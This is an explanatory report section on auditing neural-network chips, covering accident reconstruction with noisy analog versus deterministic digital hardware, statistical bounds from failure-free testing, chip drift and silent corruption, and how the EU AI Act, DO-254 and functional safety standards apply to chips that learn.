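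### Reconstructing an accident

Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist, and its log contains the camera image and the network's output, "no obstacle". If the robot uses a digital chip with repeatable behaviour and the other records are complete, an investigator can run the same image through the network on a fault-free chip. If the output is again "no obstacle", the network itself was wrong. If the output is "obstacle", the original chip may have been faulty.

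With a noisy analog chip, the investigator can only run the image many times. If the chip misses the cyclist in 30 of 1,000 runs, noise alone causes a miss in about 3% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 2–4%. Noise could therefore have caused the accident, but so could a temporary fault that has since disappeared.

Background knowledge can make one explanation more likely. Suppose such a fault is present in one run out of 1,000 and causes a miss 90% of the time. A fault then causes a miss in about 0.09% of runs, while noise causes one in about 3%, so there is only a 3% chance that a fault was responsible. If the investigator had instead seen no misses in 3,000 runs, noise would cause a miss in at most about 0.1% of runs, and the chance of a fault would rise to at least 47%. The investigator still couldn't tell which of the two caused the miss.

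Both calculations assume that the chip still behaves as it did on the day of the accident, but it may have drifted since then, or the crash may have damaged it. The robot's maker could reduce the problem by logging each layer's measured outputs, so that the investigator could at least see where the signal for the cyclist disappeared.

### From the tested chip to the chips sold

A test without failures follows the same arithmetic as an auditor's random sample of records. If each trial fails with probability p, the highest p that n independent successes can't exclude with 95% confidence is given by

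(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a chip passes all 3,000 trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because a chip with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. If it fails once, that limit rises to about 0.16%.

The 3,000 trials must be independent. A deterministic chip that gets an input right once will get it right every time, so repeating that input counts as a single trial. The engineer therefore needs 3,000 different inputs, drawn at random from those the chip will receive in use. Repeating an input on a noisy chip gives some new information, but only about how noise affects that input.

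If all 3,000 trials ran on one chip, they say nothing about the others. To cover those, the engineer has to treat each chip as one trial:

| Chips tested, all good | Share of bad chips that the test can't exclude |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A maker that tests 30 chips and then sells 10,000 could therefore have sold up to about 950 bad ones without contradicting the test result. If one chip in a thousand has a silent fault, as Meta's figure suggests, a random sample of 30 has only a 3% chance of including one. The sample also has to be drawn from the maker's whole output, because chips from one batch may share strengths and defects.

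Each chip's test has to be long enough to reveal that the chip is faulty. A chip that fails in one run out of 50 would still pass all 100 trials of a test about 13% of the time.

Digital chips are much easier to assure than analog ones. In Cankaya's tests, healthy cards of the same model returned identical bits, so under fixed conditions 3,000 trials of the network on one card are also evidence about every other healthy card of that model. The maker then only has to check that each card is healthy, though this is still difficult. By contrast, each analog chip computes a slightly different function, so the maker has to test many chips with many inputs, or test every chip before selling it.

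### Evidence goes out of date

These limits apply to the chips on the day of the test. With recalibration alone, the simulated flash-memory classifier described earlier lost more than 30 points of accuracy between day 10 and day 60. A test report for an analog chip therefore needs to include the age of the stored weights, and the result can't be assumed to hold at a later date.

Digital chips wear out, though they don't drift in this way. Of the silent corruption cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, only 25% were found in testing before deployment. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. The tests were also poor at finding such faults. Lei and colleagues ran the maker's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults, and the tests found only two. The machines had all passed similar tests before, so this probably underestimates how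 many faults the tests catch in new hardware.

A repair can also look more successful than it was. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs passed every offline test after a restart, but the same memory fault returned a month later.

Regular testing keeps the evidence current. One of Meta's systems tests the company's whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and another runs short tests alongside normal work to cover the fleet within days. If an analog chip passed 300 new trials each month without a failure, each month's results would put an upper bound of about 1% on its current failure rate. The operator couldn't pool ten months of trials to claim a bound of 0.1%, because the chip might have changed during that time.

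### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires records but not exact repetition. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law also lists a minimum:

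- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who checked the result

An auditor could not learn the GPU model, the software version or the batch size from any of these items. An operator could therefore meet the minimum requirements and still be unable to repeat the computation.

Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. This concerns how well a system performs, not whether it returns the same bits. A noisy chip could comply if its accuracy stayed stable, but an analog chip that lost 30 points of accuracy in two months would clearly have trouble complying.

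These duties didn't yet apply in late 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the new dates for logging as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

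Machinery will come under its own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery regulation, and the additions are due to apply by 2 August 2028. The July amendment also changed aviation's separate regulation.

European and American regulators accept DO-254, a guidance document published in 2000, for electronic hardware in aircraft. Developers who follow it write requirements, trace the design to them and verify the result, with more evidence for more critical functions. A device counts as simple only if deterministic tests and analysis can show that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions. A neural network accelerator would almost certainly count as complex, so its maker would have to rely more on evidence about how the team designed and checked it. DO-254 doesn't require two devices to return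 identical bits, though devices that do would be much easier to verify.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint document for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. Its drafts concentrate on networks that engineers train and freeze beforehand, an approach that would not cover a chip that kept learning in flight.

Functional safety standards, which cover equipment that has to prevent accidents, allow for random hardware failures. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial equipment, sets four safety levels. For equipment in continuous use, the third level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. ISO 26262 sets similar targets for cars. Both standards treat design errors separately and require a careful development process to prevent them. At the upper three levels, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also advises against software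 that reconfigures itself while running, which is a problem for chips that learn.

Testing alone can't establish such low rates. By the rule of three (3/n), demonstrating the third level would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 3,400 years on one device. Engineers instead combine known component failure rates with circuits that detect faults and switch to a safe state. Faults are easy to detect in digital chips because a circuit can compare the outputs of two copies bit by bit. Comparing two analog chips would require a tolerance, and faults that changed the output by less than that would go unnoticed.

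### Do the rules fit chips that learn?

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argued in February 2026 that current AI rules fit neuromorphic systems badly. These are systems built on brain-inspired hardware, such as spiking chips. They identify three assumptions that such systems break:

| What regulators assume | What Kashif and colleagues say happens on neuromorphic chips |
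|---|---|
| More computing means more capability and risk | Chips work with sparse spikes, which the usual counts of arithmetic operations don't measure |
| Auditors can inspect fixed weights | Weights change on the chip during use |
| Training ends before use, with documented data | The chip keeps learning from its surroundings |

The most convincing argument is that a chip's weights can change after certification, so a chip certified in January may be computing something else by June. A regulator could require a new test after every change, but a chip that learns continuously would always need another test and could never be deployed.

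The argument about computing power is weaker. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the computing used to train a model. Kashif and colleagues' main example is IBM's NorthPole chip, which ran a language model with about 73 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA H100. But that model had fixed weights, and running it efficiently doesn't change how much computing its training took. The paper also lists a US executive order and a Canadian bill as binding, but the government had revoked the order in January 2025 and the bill never became law.

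Kashif and colleagues also say that neuromorphic systems are hard to freeze, copy or inspect. This is true of some analog chips, but not of all digital ones. For example, Nijsink and colleagues switched off learning on the digital chip ODIN and read out its whole weight memory.

As a partial solution, Kashif and colleagues propose publishing a weight-change ratio, the fraction of a chip's weights that the learning rule has changed in a given period. A sudden rise could show that the chip is adapting to something new or that someone has tampered with it, and the maker wouldn't have to reveal the weights.

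The ratio would be a useful alarm, but it doesn't measure the size of the changes. Ten thousand tiny adjustments would raise it more than one large change to a critical weight. It also counts only changes that the learning rule makes, so the 492 bits that flipped in the neutron beam wouldn't have affected it. Comparing stored copies of the weights would reveal both the size of the changes and the flipped bits.

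### Is exact repetition necessary?

The argument for requiring exact repetition is accountability. Kashif and colleagues warn that learning without a clear audit trail could lead to behaviour that nobody can reproduce or explain, which would make it hard to assign liability. A company could blame any harmful output on noise, and an outsider could not refute it. With exact replay, the company has to provide a log that produces the disputed output when replayed. *Gemini* gives a more practical reason, calling deterministic infrastructure "a crucial ingredient" of stable training because it let Google's engineers find the causes of failures quickly.

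Engineers have long relied on physical parts that never behave exactly alike. Two bolts from the same box break under slightly different loads, so the manufacturer tests a sample and the designer keeps the load well below what the weakest likely bolt can hold. An analog chip could have a similar margin. If the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest by five standard deviations of the noise, and the noise follows a bell curve, the chip gets the answer wrong in about three runs out of ten million. Confirming this by testing alone would take about ten million runs without a failure, so the estimate depends on the noise model being accurate.

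The comparison with bolts applies to the hardware but not to the network. A bolt that holds a heavy load will also hold a lighter one, but a network that recognises one picture may fail on another that looks almost the same. A repeatable chip doesn't solve this problem, because the network would make the same mistake every time.

Exact repetition therefore seems too strict as a general requirement for accountability. Courts regularly decide who was responsible for a car crash that nobody can repeat, using tyre marks, witnesses and maintenance records. A noisy chip can be acceptable on the same basis if its maker has measured the noise, left an adequate margin and kept good records. Statistics help much less when the dispute is about a single output, such as whether a company altered one answer. For an analog chip, the operator would have to record the measured output at the time, in a form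 nobody could change later.
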